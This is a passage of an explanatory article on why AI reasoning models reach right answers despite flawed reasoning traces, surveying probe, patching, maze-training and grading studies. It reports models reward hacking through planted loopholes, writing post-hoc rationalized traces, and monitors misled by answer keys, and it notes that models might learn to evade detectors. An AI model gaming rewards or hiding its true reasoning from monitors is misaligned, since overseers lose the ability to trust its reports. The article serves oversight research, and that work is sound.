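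Individual patches succeeded roughly a quarter of the time. To test whether the content of the saved states mattered, the researchers took patches that had worked in Llama and replaced them with random numbers of the same overall size. Only 20.7% still gave the right answer, so the content usually mattered, though disturbing the model was sometimes enough to produce the right answer. When the original trace had led to a wrong answer, far fewer patches succeeded, with a median of 8% per problem.

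A successful patch doesn't necessarily mean that the saved state contained the solution. Many patches made Llama write out its reasoning again, although the prompt had told it not to. With a patch, Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote a full solution but 10.8% of the time when it gave only a final answer, little better than the 8.7% it achieved without any patch. The states that worked best came from the first quarter of the trace, before the model had written most of its calculations. They may have carried a good understanding of the problem, or mainly a tendency to solve it step by step.

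In one problem, an oven set to 450 degrees actually reaches 468, and the question is what setting will give 520. In the original trace, the model found that the oven runs 4% too hot, but then raised 520 by 4% and wrongly answered 541. After a patch, it divided 520 by 1.04 and correctly got 500. The model could evidently solve the problem, but it wrote the solution only in the second run. The first run did contain a state that could help produce that solution.

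### Information a model may not use

Reading information from a model's hidden states doesn't show that the model uses it. A thermometer can reveal that a room is too hot even if nothing in the room responds to the temperature. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for signs of error inside models.

One study trained a probe to predict from a model's hidden states whether a trace would end in a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe rated a wrong trace as more likely to fail than a right one 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model's stated confidence was much less informative, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. Even the hidden states from the first step predicted the outcome fairly well.

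The researchers then tried to use this signal to improve the model's answers. Removing the pattern associated with errors from the hidden states raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Asking the model to revise its answers made it slightly less accurate. When the model made 12 attempts at each problem, choosing the attempt with the best probe score gave 62% accuracy, while choosing the most common answer gave 75%. Blending in hidden states from a correct attempt at the same problem often ruined the output.

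Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The probe may instead have learned mainly to recognize hard problems, which would let it predict which traces fail across many problems, but not which of 12 attempts at the same problem to choose. But wrong attempts scored modestly higher than right ones on the same problem. The failed interventions don't prove that the model never uses the signal, since blending whole hidden states is crude and could have damaged much else.

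Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had more success with probes that judged individual steps. The best were up to 85% accurate, and using their scores to choose among possible next steps improved the final answers. But GPT-4o wrote the incorrect steps in the training data, while many of the correct ones came from existing solutions, so the probes may partly have learned to recognize GPT-4o's writing. The experiment also shows only that an outside program can use the information. There was stronger evidence that the model itself used its internal information in the addition example, where researchers suppressed parts of the calculation and watched the output change.

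### Training on irrelevant traces

A group led by Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University asked whether the content of traces matters during training. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A* explores the cell with the lowest value of

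f = steps from the start + estimated steps to the goal

Each trace lists the cells that the algorithm considered and closed, so a program can check every step. Reasoning in ordinary English is harder to judge.

The researchers trained some models on correct traces and others on traces swapped between mazes. The swapped traces looked normal but described a search through a different maze. The final path was always correct for the maze in the question. The researchers later trained the models with outcome reward.

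| Traces in the training data | Mazes without loops | After outcome reward | Mazes with random walls | After outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 10.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| **Correct** | 79.9% | 89.6% | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| **Swapped** | 83.3% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 98.5% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they found more correct paths than the models trained on correct traces. Training with outcome reward could also make the traces worse while improving the answers. For the model trained on correct traces for mazes with random walls, the share of right answers that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4% after this training.

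Valmeekam and colleagues swapped the traces in the training data. They did not take a model trained on correct traces and give it a false one while it was solving a maze, although people often describe the experiment as replacing a model's reasoning with nonsense without harming its answers. A model trained on swapped traces has to learn to find the path without relying on the trace. A model trained on correct traces may depend on them, in which case a mistake in a long search could ruin its answer. That might explain why it sometimes did worse than the model trained on swapped traces.

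The large gap between swapped traces and no traces is still unexplained. The extra tokens may give the model room for hidden computation, as filler tokens do, or the longer training examples may help it learn the structure of mazes. Accuracy also fell when only some of the traces were swapped, then recovered as the swapped share increased. Valmeekam and colleagues take this as a sign that consistency matters more than meaning.

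The group found a less clear pattern with ordinary language. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) studied distillation, in which a small model learns from example solutions, usually written by a larger one. They trained two small models to answer questions about short texts. Each training trace classified the question and picked out the relevant facts, either correctly or with deliberate errors, but the final answer was always correct.

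| Questions | Model | No trace | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Events that overlap in time** | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| **Web searches** | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| **Short invented stories** | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

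Models trained on wrong traces did better than models trained on correct ones in three of the six comparisons and worse in the other three. In four of the six, a model trained without traces did better than one trained on correct traces, and in a fifth it did almost as well. These questions therefore usually didn't require a trace, so they are a poor test of whether a useful trace needs to be correct. The models trained on wrong traces also didn't always write wrong ones. On the questions about time, they still picked out the relevant facts in 57% and 74% of cases.

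In a separate test, Bhambri and colleagues found that training on DeepSeek R1's own long traces gave the best accuracy for all but one model. But 100 people who rated different kinds of traces found R1's the hardest to follow, so a trace that is useful for training a model may not be a good explanation for a person.

### Retrieval or reasoning

Kambhampati explains such results by saying that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he told Quanta Magazine lies between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a model has absorbed vast numbers of worked examples, and the trace makes it more likely to produce a suitable continuation. He compares this to mumbling words to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. The group's paper *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) therefore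 objects to treating an "aha" in a trace as a sign of sudden insight.

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks current models reason as people do. He dismisses some well-known critical papers from 2025, including one from Apple in which models failed on puzzles above a certain complexity. He attributes Apple's results to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and says models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem.

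Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, takes a middle position. She accepts that writing a trace improves a model's answers, but says that the trace may not reflect what happens inside the model and that much of it can be removed without harm. In one 2025 study of open models, 30% to 60% of the steps had little effect on the answers to mathematics problems. Mitchell compares reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is useful although nobody fully understands how it reaches its predictions. She still wants models to be right for the right reasons so that people can trust them, especially when the answer is hard to check.

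The experiments support Mitchell's position best. They show that traces can help without accurately describing the model's computation, but they don't show that the hidden process is retrieval. A model that adds 3 and 4 correctly after writing 6 may be calculating or remembering. A model that proves something nobody had proved before cannot have retrieved the whole proof. It could still have combined familiar pieces, much as pattern recognition might contribute to a mathematician's intuition, but then the dispute is partly about what to call reasoning.

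Bubeck's point about obsolete models is a fair reason not to apply these percentages to current systems. The experiments with planted errors, patches and probes all used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 15 billion. The maze models were far smaller. Everyone Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that such findings may not carry over to the best models. But the age of the evidence does not show that new models reason like people. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the experiments on leading commercial models, because their developers keep the raw traces and hidden states private.

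Filler tokens are an exception because anyone who can write a prompt can test them. Researchers have reported that they improve the performance of both Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, though they did not help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5. If that trend has continued, newer models can do more of their work without writing it down, and an error in the trace is weaker evidence about whether they can solve the problem.

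## Tests that tell the explanations apart

A right answer with a flawed trace fits every explanation considered so far, but the explanations differ in what should happen when someone changes the question, interrupts the model or asks it again. A model can rationalize either a remembered answer or one produced by a reliable hidden calculation, so the table separates those two sources and has no column for rationalization.

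| Test | Luck | Recalled or hinted answer | Sound argument with a local fault | Tacit reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fresh variants of the problem** | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong, sometimes with the original answer | Mostly right | Mostly right |
| **Repeated sampling** | Answers vary, unless the model repeats one bad method | Same answer, varying arguments | Same answer, and a slip usually disappears | Same answer, varying arguments |
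| **Cutting the trace short** | Early answers are often different | Same answer from the start | Same answer only near the end | Same answer early, at least on easy questions |
| **Altering a step** | Answer changes if a written method produced it | Answer stays the same | Answer usually changes | Answer stays the same |
| **Asking for a second derivation** | A different answer or another bad argument | Same answer, often with another bad argument | Same answer with a sound argument | Same answer, with or without a sound argument |
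| **Reading internal states with a probe** | Little sign of the answer beforehand | Answer detectable before the trace | Answer detectable as the steps accumulate | Answer or unwritten intermediate results detectable early |

No single test separates all the explanations. Only fresh variants of a problem clearly distinguish recalled answers from tacit reasoning, because in both cases something other than the written argument determined the answer. But variants can't distinguish tacit reasoning from a sound argument with a local fault, since both are reliable. An overseer therefore needs at least one test of whether the answers are reliable and one of where they came from.

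The predictions are also only tendencies. Tacit reasoning may use the trace's tokens as working space, as the filler-token experiments suggest, so it can fail when the trace is cut short. An answer may survive an altered step because the model ignored the trace or because it redid the calculation, as models often seemed to do after planted errors. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) adds that a model with a confident first answer may do better by returning to that answer than by following a mistake through to its conclusion.

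### Fresh variants and Bayes' rule

The odds formula for convincing arguments is one form of Bayes' rule, which can also compare several explanations at once. To update the probability of each explanation, we multiply its starting probability by the chance of the observed result if that explanation is true, then divide by the sum of these products for all the explanations.

Suppose a model has given a right answer with a bad argument, and we consider a lucky guess, a recalled answer and reliable tacit reasoning equally likely. We write five new versions of the problem, and the model gets four right. If an explanation implies a success rate of p on each version, and the results are independent, the chance of exactly four right is

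5p⁴(1 − p)

| Explanation | Success rate on variants | Chance of four right out of five | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lucky guess** | 0.1 | 0.00045 | 0.1% |
| **Recalled answer** | 0.2 | 0.0064 | 1.9% |
| **Tacit reasoning** | 0.9 | 0.328 | 98.0% |

The 98% from these five short questions depends on which explanations we include. If we add a sound argument with a local fault, and give it the same starting probability and success rate (0.9) as tacit reasoning, each ends up with a probability of about 49.5%. The test shows that the model is reliable on these variants, but not where the answer came from.

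The result also depends on how different the variants are. If we change only the numbers, a model that remembers a worked solution can plug the new numbers into it. Its success rate is then much higher than 0.2.

| Success rate of recall on the variants | Probability of tacit reasoning after four right out of five |
|---|---|
| **0.2** | 98% |
| **0.5** | 68% |
| **0.8** | 44% |

In the last row, recall is the more likely explanation. Adding more variants of the same kind separates the explanations only slowly. For example, if recall succeeds 80% of the time and the model gets 18 out of 20 right, the probability of tacit reasoning is only 68%.

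Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, compared near and far variants by rewriting 279 difficult competition problems in two ways. The original method still solved the simple version, while the hard version had similar wording but needed a different method. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, got 94.3% of the originals right, 95.0% of the simple versions and 78.5% of the hard ones. Testing only the simple versions would have suggested that its methods carried over perfectly.

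In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The chance that the three sit next to each other is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the presenters have an order, and both the first and the third must sit next to the second. There are 10 choices for the second presenter and 2 ways to arrange the neighbors, so 20 of the 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible orders work, and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this version right in 10 of 20 attempts, but in some of the others it reduced the problem to the original and answered 1/12.

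A wrong answer of 1/12 points to memory much more strongly than another wrong number would. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies the same idea by changing one number in a question to see whether a model repeats its old answer. But not every failure on a far variant comes from memory, since these variants are also harder for a model that reasons well. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40% to memorization.

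Those models are now old, and near variants have become even less useful. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), changing the names or numbers in 1,000 school problems lowered the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, by only 1.3 percentage points. That could mean the model reasons reliably about such problems or has seen very many like them. An overseer who will use it only for such problems may not need to know which explanation is right.

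### How many answers were possible

Sometimes one right answer is enough to rule out a guess. If a competent solver succeeds 90% of the time, a right answer multiplies the odds that the solver is competent rather than guessing by 0.9 divided by the chance of guessing correctly. That factor is only 1.8 for a yes-or-no question, but 900 for a question with 1,000 equally plausible answers.

Benchmarks also differ in how often guessing gives the right answer. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) calls StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, a weak instrument for detecting hidden reasoning because guessing gets half of them right. Guessing almost never works on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with numerical answers.

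The test with variants is also weaker for yes-or-no questions. If guessing and recall each succeed half the time on new questions, four correct answers out of five raise the probability of tacit reasoning from 33% to only 51%. Raising it to 98% would take about 11 correct answers out of 12.

A large answer space doesn't rule out recall, since a model can remember a long formula as easily as a short one. A test rules out both guessing and recall only if its answer is hard to guess and new. The 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture met both conditions.

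The conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length, using a polynomial for each output. The Jacobian determinant of such a map is calculated from its rates of change and measures how it stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, then near any given point the map sends different points to different places. The conjecture is that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map reverses the first. The first map would then never send two different points to the same place, however far apart they were.

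On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the company's model Claude Fable. It sends (x, y, z) to the three values

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, so the first output coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to two different points.

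Checking the determinant takes a little more algebra, but in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calls the whole verification extremely quick. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the counterexample with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

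Tao also argues that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. Its highest-degree polynomial has degree 7, so the determinant could have had degree 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them must be zero for the determinant to be constant. Three polynomials of degree 7 have only 360 coefficients to adjust. This count is a rough guide, because some families of maps make the coefficients vanish automatically. Monash Lens explains in *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* that it is easy to find maps with a constant determinant or maps that merge points, but hard to find one that does both.

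When Monash Lens published its account, neither Alpöge's prompt nor the model's output was public. Even without a trace to read, outsiders could treat the map itself as strong evidence that a capable process had produced it, because a blind guess would almost certainly have failed and there was no known counterexample to remember. If a model had only been asked whether the conjecture was true, answering "no" would also have been correct, but it would have been weaker evidence because a random choice between yes and no is right half the time.

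The counterexample is weaker evidence about how to divide the credit between the model and the people using it. Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, and Anthropic later said that some encouragement in the prompt had helped. Outsiders also don't know how many attempts failed, so they can't work out a success rate. Anyone can check this map and then trust it, but that is no reason to trust the same system's next answer if it is harder to check.

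### Asking the model again

Repeating a question many times can expose a random guess, because the answers will vary, but not a bad method that the model uses every time. Althoubi (2026) investigated how often a model's wrong answers agree with each other in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*.

The experiment used two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Althoubi asked each question eight times in each mode and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would match. If six of the eight answers are wrong, four of them being 12 and two being 15, that chance is

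(4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 14/30, or about 47%

The average was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered both models and five benchmarks. For the larger model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the average rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also makes a model right more often, so the questions it still gets wrong may be unusual. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only questions that the model had got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without. Nine comparisons had enough of these questions, and the average was again higher with reasoning in all nine.

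Agreement between a reasoning model's answers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because two wrong answers often match. It may still be useful, because wrong answers had fewer chances to agree when the models used reasoning. They got fewer than half of their attempts right on about 14% of questions with reasoning, compared with 37% without it. On multiple-choice questions, agreement can also depend on where an option appears in the list. Althoubi cites a study in which reordering the options cut the accuracy of majority voting from 50% to 29%.

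A second derivation is more informative than a second answer, but only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Grunwald's false theorem, for example, had two separate wrong proofs. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), an account of people and AI working together, warns that checking a construction against another with the same assumptions "is not validation". One case involved a chain of five reductions, each checked only against the one before it. A 20-line program then compared the end of the chain with seven values, five of which came from independent methods, and all seven matched. Euler's numerical check of his sum was also independent of his doubtful product formula for the sine.

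Ren and colleagues tested instructions against shortcuts, but these could not separate luck from tacit reasoning, because a model that can't supply a proper derivation may still have had a good way of finding the answer.

### Cutting the trace short

If a model can give its final answer after a small part of its trace, the rest probably wasn't needed to reach that answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, used this idea to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the intended task.

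Researchers trained small models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one mathematics task, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the grading program accepted any negative number as correct. For programming problems, either the prompt contained the solution or the grader accepted any program with the word "else" in it. To identify answers copied from the prompt, the researchers replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed.

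One question asked how many carrots a horse could earn by moving around a chessboard, and the disguised answer was 0. In its trace, the model calculated that the horse would earn 2 carrots, but then concluded that the horse would earn 0 because it would always pay more in rent than it earned. The answer received full reward although the trace contradicted itself.

The researchers' method, TRACE, cuts a trace at several points and makes the model answer at each one. For mathematics, they sampled five answers per cut and averaged the rewards. They plotted the average reward against the share of the trace written before each cut and measured the area under the curve. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

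| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model that needs its trace** | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.275 |
| **Model that copies the answer** | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |

TRACE flags a response if its area is greater than the same model's average before training. Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with a much larger AI model that read the full trace and looked for cheating. They scored both with F1, which combines the share of cheating responses caught with the share of flags that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. When the model being tested had 3 billion parameters and the answer was in the prompt, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 on mathematics and the larger model scored about 0.7. On programming, TRACE scored 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1. TRACE still scored above 0.8 when only some of the mathematics training problems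 had a loophole.

These results are strong, but the researchers planted the loopholes themselves. The comparison also requires a starting model that doesn't already cheat. Wang and colleagues warn that TRACE works poorly on multiple-choice questions, where models can guess, and that a model that writes too much on easy problems will get a high score without cheating. They also expect, but did not test, that models would learn to evade TRACE if developers penalized high scores during training.

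An early answer can also come from ordinary competence. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes and forced early answers to find when the large open models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS settled on an answer. On MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall, the answer was often detectable almost from the start, long before a reader could find it in the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, it usually emerged gradually. Stopping once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

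A model that can answer when its reasoning trace is cut short may have copied a hint, remembered a fact or solved an easy problem. Wang and colleagues also changed the hint, which is how they could tell that their models had cheated. Cutting the trace alone would have shown only that the models didn't need most of it.

### Probes and a benchmark of detection methods

Probes can find signs of an answer or an error before the model writes it, but it is often unclear what they have detected. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained a probe on Qwen3-8B's internal states after only four tokens of reasoning. When the probe compared a trace that would end in a right answer with one that would end in a wrong answer, it ranked the right one higher 84% of the time. The figure fell to 77% among easy problems alone and 72% among hard ones, so part of the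 probe's success came from detecting how hard the problem was.

Another part may have come from the limit of 512 tokens per response. The model solved only 32% of the hard problems under this limit. In Althoubi's experiments, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, it solved about 95% of a similar set, though that set also included easier problems. Many of David's "wrong" answers may therefore have been unfinished, in which case the probe was partly predicting response length.

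A better way to test a detector is to compare its ratings with the judgments of people who have read the traces. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) used a benchmark in which human annotators labeled about 1,300 traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random unfaithful trace as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so guessing scores 0.5.

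Three automatic measures that need little compute scored a moderate 0.63 to 0.67 at detecting unfaithful traces among right answers. On wrong answers, no automatic measure was detectably better than chance. An AI judge that read the whole response did better, scoring 0.83 on right answers and 0.68 on wrong ones. Across all traces, a detector that used only whether the answer was wrong would score about 0.70, because 69% of the unfaithful traces had wrong answers. A detector can therefore look useful on the full benchmark even if it mostly recognizes wrong answers.

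Right answers are the relevant cases here, and the measures had a strange flaw on them. Two of the three exceeded chance only after the researchers reversed their direction. One of these removes each step in turn and calculates

score = average of |P(answer with full trace) − P(answer without that step)|

A high score should mean that the answer depends on the written steps and the trace is faithful. But among right answers, traces labeled genuine averaged 0.23 and those labeled post hoc averaged 0.41. Used as intended, the measure scored 0.33, well below chance. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can fill in a missing step, while one that depends on a particular rationalization can't. If so, an answer that stays the same when a step is removed is sometimes a sign of competence.

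This result might not apply to cutting a trace short. A model can reconstruct a single removed step from the later steps, but cutting the trace removes those too. *CASE* (2026) cites a study that ranks forced early answers among the most reliable measures of faithfulness.

The human labels are uncertain too, since annotators can't see what produced an answer and may have known whether it was right. Angdembay and colleagues therefore built a second test without annotators. They took problems that a model had got wrong, suggested the right answer, and kept the traces in which the model switched to it without mentioning the suggestion. Removing steps again gave results in the wrong direction, with scores of 0.39 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.25 for Qwen-2.5-7B. But the model solved 59% of these problems on a new attempt without the suggestion, so it could sometimes solve many of them unaided.

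Probes gave mixed results on the human labels. A probe could partly separate faithful from unfaithful traces in Llama when the answer was wrong, and in Qwen when the answer was right. Neither probe worked on the other kind of answer. Probes trained on models that had been told to justify a given answer also failed on the labeled traces. Rationalizations written on request seem to be a poor model of the ones that occur naturally, though they are easy to collect.

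Combining tests can help if they detect different things. On Llama's wrong answers, the probe's scores were almost uncorrelated with the AI judge's, and using both was modestly better than using the judge alone, though the sample had only 144 traces. A forced early answer and a probe for the final answer overlap much more, because both detect that the model settled on its answer early. Treating them as independent in Bayes' rule would count much of the same evidence twice.

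## What overseers should do

A right answer makes flaws in a reasoning trace easier for overseers to miss. AI models that grade reasoning are especially likely to miss them, but people sometimes do too.

### Right answers hide bad arguments

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, measured the effect with 1,001 flawed solutions to school and competition mathematics problems. They started with sound solutions and introduced flaws in one of four ways, always keeping the original answer. They deleted an essential step, put the steps in random order, removed a fact from the question so that the solution relied on a number the question no longer gave, or had a model write a circular solution that asserted the answer in scholarly language without deriving it.

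Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw. The models also solved the original problems and graded a set of sound solutions and a set of solutions with wrong answers. The researchers gave 195 people the same tasks on a smaller set of school problems.

| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| **Solving the problem** | 94.7% or higher | 80.8% |
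| **Grading a sound solution** | 90.5% to 96.6% | 83.1% |
| **Grading a flawed solution with a wrong answer** | 97.4% to 99.9% | 80.3% |
| **Grading a flawed solution with the right answer** | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

The models did well wherever comparing answers was enough. Newer models did much better on the last task. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored lowest at 25.2%, GPT-5 scored 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 83.4%. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the models also graded harder problems, on which they did worse. But people were only 6 points worse at catching these flaws than at solving problems, while even Fable 5 was at least 11 points worse.

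The models' written evaluations suggest one reason is that they often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answers matched, and then overlooked the flaw or excused it. An AI annotator classified these evaluations and agreed with human labels about three-quarters of the time.

The researchers also trained a probe on GPT-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, using only solutions that the model had graded correctly. On new solutions of this kind, the probe distinguished sound from flawed reasoning 89% of the time. On flawed solutions that the model had graded as sound, it did worse than chance. This result is weak evidence on its own, because the model's verdict was always correct in the training data, so the probe may have learned to predict the verdict. Better evidence comes from a second probe, whose training data included flaws the model had missed. It still detected such flaws only about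 as often as chance, so the model probably did not represent them in a form that a simple probe can read.

Finally, the researchers added 1 to the answers of flawed solutions that four open models had accepted. The models then rejected between 50% and 87% of them. Copying only the internal activations for the wrong answer into a run with the right answer had a similar effect. The answer clearly influences the verdict, but changing it also introduces a new error, and a good grader should reject the solution for that error. The models also criticized the reasoning more often after the change, which is stronger evidence that the answer affects how they judge reasoning, though this finding depends on the same AI annotator.

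### Is it wrong to forgive a missing step?

Referees often forgive missing steps, so the models may have been reasonable to do the same. In one problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, once after 20 miles and once 15 miles before the end. The solution states that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the distance between the stops as 25 miles without showing the subtraction 40 − 15. DeepSeek R1 identified the omission but excused it on the grounds that the student must have done the subtraction "internally".

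A referee would probably agree. Any reader can supply the subtraction, so the solution isn't broken in the sense used here. People were also close to chance when grading solutions with a missing step. The grading instructions listed "logical leaps" as a serious fault, but none of their six worked examples contained one.

Even one of the circular solutions is partly defensible. In the problem, a collection of 60 vehicles has twice as many cars as trucks, and the student invokes an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to assert that there are 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks. Sun and colleagues object that the model credited the student with an equation the student never wrote. But the student does correctly note that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60, which is enough to verify the answer.

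The objection fails for questions with a missing fact. If a question never gives the number of students in a class, no routine step can justify a solution that uses 24. The objection also doesn't excuse full marks for shuffled steps, because the instructions included an example of a shuffled solution scored 1 out of 3. So models do miss serious errors, though probably less often than the study suggests.

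An overseer can ask a grader to first list every step it had to supply, and then judge whether the argument works. This usually lets the overseer tell whether the grader forgave a gap or missed it, because the grader will list only the gaps it noticed.

### Monitors that know the answer

Developers usually test monitors on problems with an answer key, but letting a monitor see the key can inflate its score. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight models as monitors on their 237 physics solutions, with and without the answer. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions a monitor flags and the share of clean ones it passes. The monitors averaged 0.637 without the answer and 0.796 when given the answer and a warning that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

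But the answer did not help with the cases that matter here. The monitors flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers, but 8 points fewer of the 24 solutions that combined a right answer with a false step. With so few cases, that decline could be chance. A program that ignored the reasoning and simply flagged every wrong answer would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and pass all 130 clean ones, which gives

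balanced accuracy = (83/107 + 130/130) / 2 = 0.888

This program would beat the monitors' average while missing all 24 of those cases.

The researchers then gave seven of the monitors false answer keys. When the key matched a solution's wrong answer, the share of these solutions that the monitors flagged was 39 percentage points lower than with no key. Even Claude Fable 5, a strong monitor, flagged 83% of them without a key but only 19% with the false one. Without a key, monitors had correctly identified the first false step in 177 cases, but with the false key they passed 98 of those solutions as free of errors. False keys also made the monitors reject sound solutions, and they usually blamed a step in the middle of the derivation.

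Real answer keys contain mistakes too. Of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense.

An overseer should therefore have the monitor judge the trace and name the first false step before it sees the answer. Revealing the answer afterward can still help. In the study, monitors that were shown the answer after judging located the first false step 42% of the time, up from 26% without it. But they also withdrew some correct flags, so the overseer should keep the original verdict.

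### The same problem in tutoring

Teachers have long seen pupils get the right answer for the wrong reason. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) analyzed 20,964 student responses to 15 mathematics questions on a teaching platform. Experts had found 343 right answers with flawed reasoning, and 71% of these came from two questions.

One question asked for (−8) − (−5). Some students subtracted 5 from 8 and put a minus sign in front because the numbers were negative, which gave the right answer, −3. For (−5) − (−8), the same rule gives −3 again, but the answer is 3. Anyone who writes test questions for students or models can work out what answers common mistakes would produce and choose numbers that make those answers wrong.

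The best model in the study, Gemini 3 Flash, caught 84% of the flawed explanations in a test set of 61, while a small model trained for the task caught 57%. But Gemini also misjudged 6% of sound explanations, which are far more common, so most of its flags would be mistaken. Imran and Bulathwela estimate about 4.3 false alarms for every flaw caught. In their own data, about 60% of all responses were right and soundly explained, which suggests a ratio closer to 2.6.

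So a flag should lead to a follow-up question before any penalty. *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), which builds on this study, proposes assessing the method separately from the answer and verifying a suspected misconception before escalating it.

### Responding to each explanation

Once an overseer has confirmed a flaw, the right response depends on what produced the answer.

| Explanation | The answer | The trace | The training signal |
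|---|---|---|---|
| **Luck** | Do not rely on it without a separate check | Treat it as a method that usually fails | Withhold credit until the model solves variants |
| **Rationalization** | Trust it only as far as its real source | Do not use it as an explanation | Remove hints and leaked answers |
| **Local fault** | Wait for a checked repair | Keep the sound steps | Give partial credit, and reward admitting the fault |
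| **Tacit reasoning** | Rely on it where the model has a tested record | Do not treat it as a measure of ability | Reward results on varied problems, and train written arguments separately |

When a model can reach right answers by luck, the most useful step is to make guesses less likely to earn credit. In an earlier example, a model solved 5% of a set of hard questions and guessed on the rest, with a 10% chance of success, so 66% of its right answers were guesses. Suppose it now gets credit only if it also answers a new variant of the question correctly. If its guesses are independent and it can solve every variant of a question it understands, guesses make up only 16% of the credited answers. With two variants, the share falls to 2%.

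The variants have to expose the faulty method. Yeadon and colleagues describe a model that had to count how many values in a spectrum were below 14. It wrongly assumed that all the nonzero values came in equal pairs. One supposed pair was actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but both values were below 14, so the count was right. Changing 14 to 15 would probably not have revealed the mistake, but changing it to 11.82, between the two values, would have made the count wrong.

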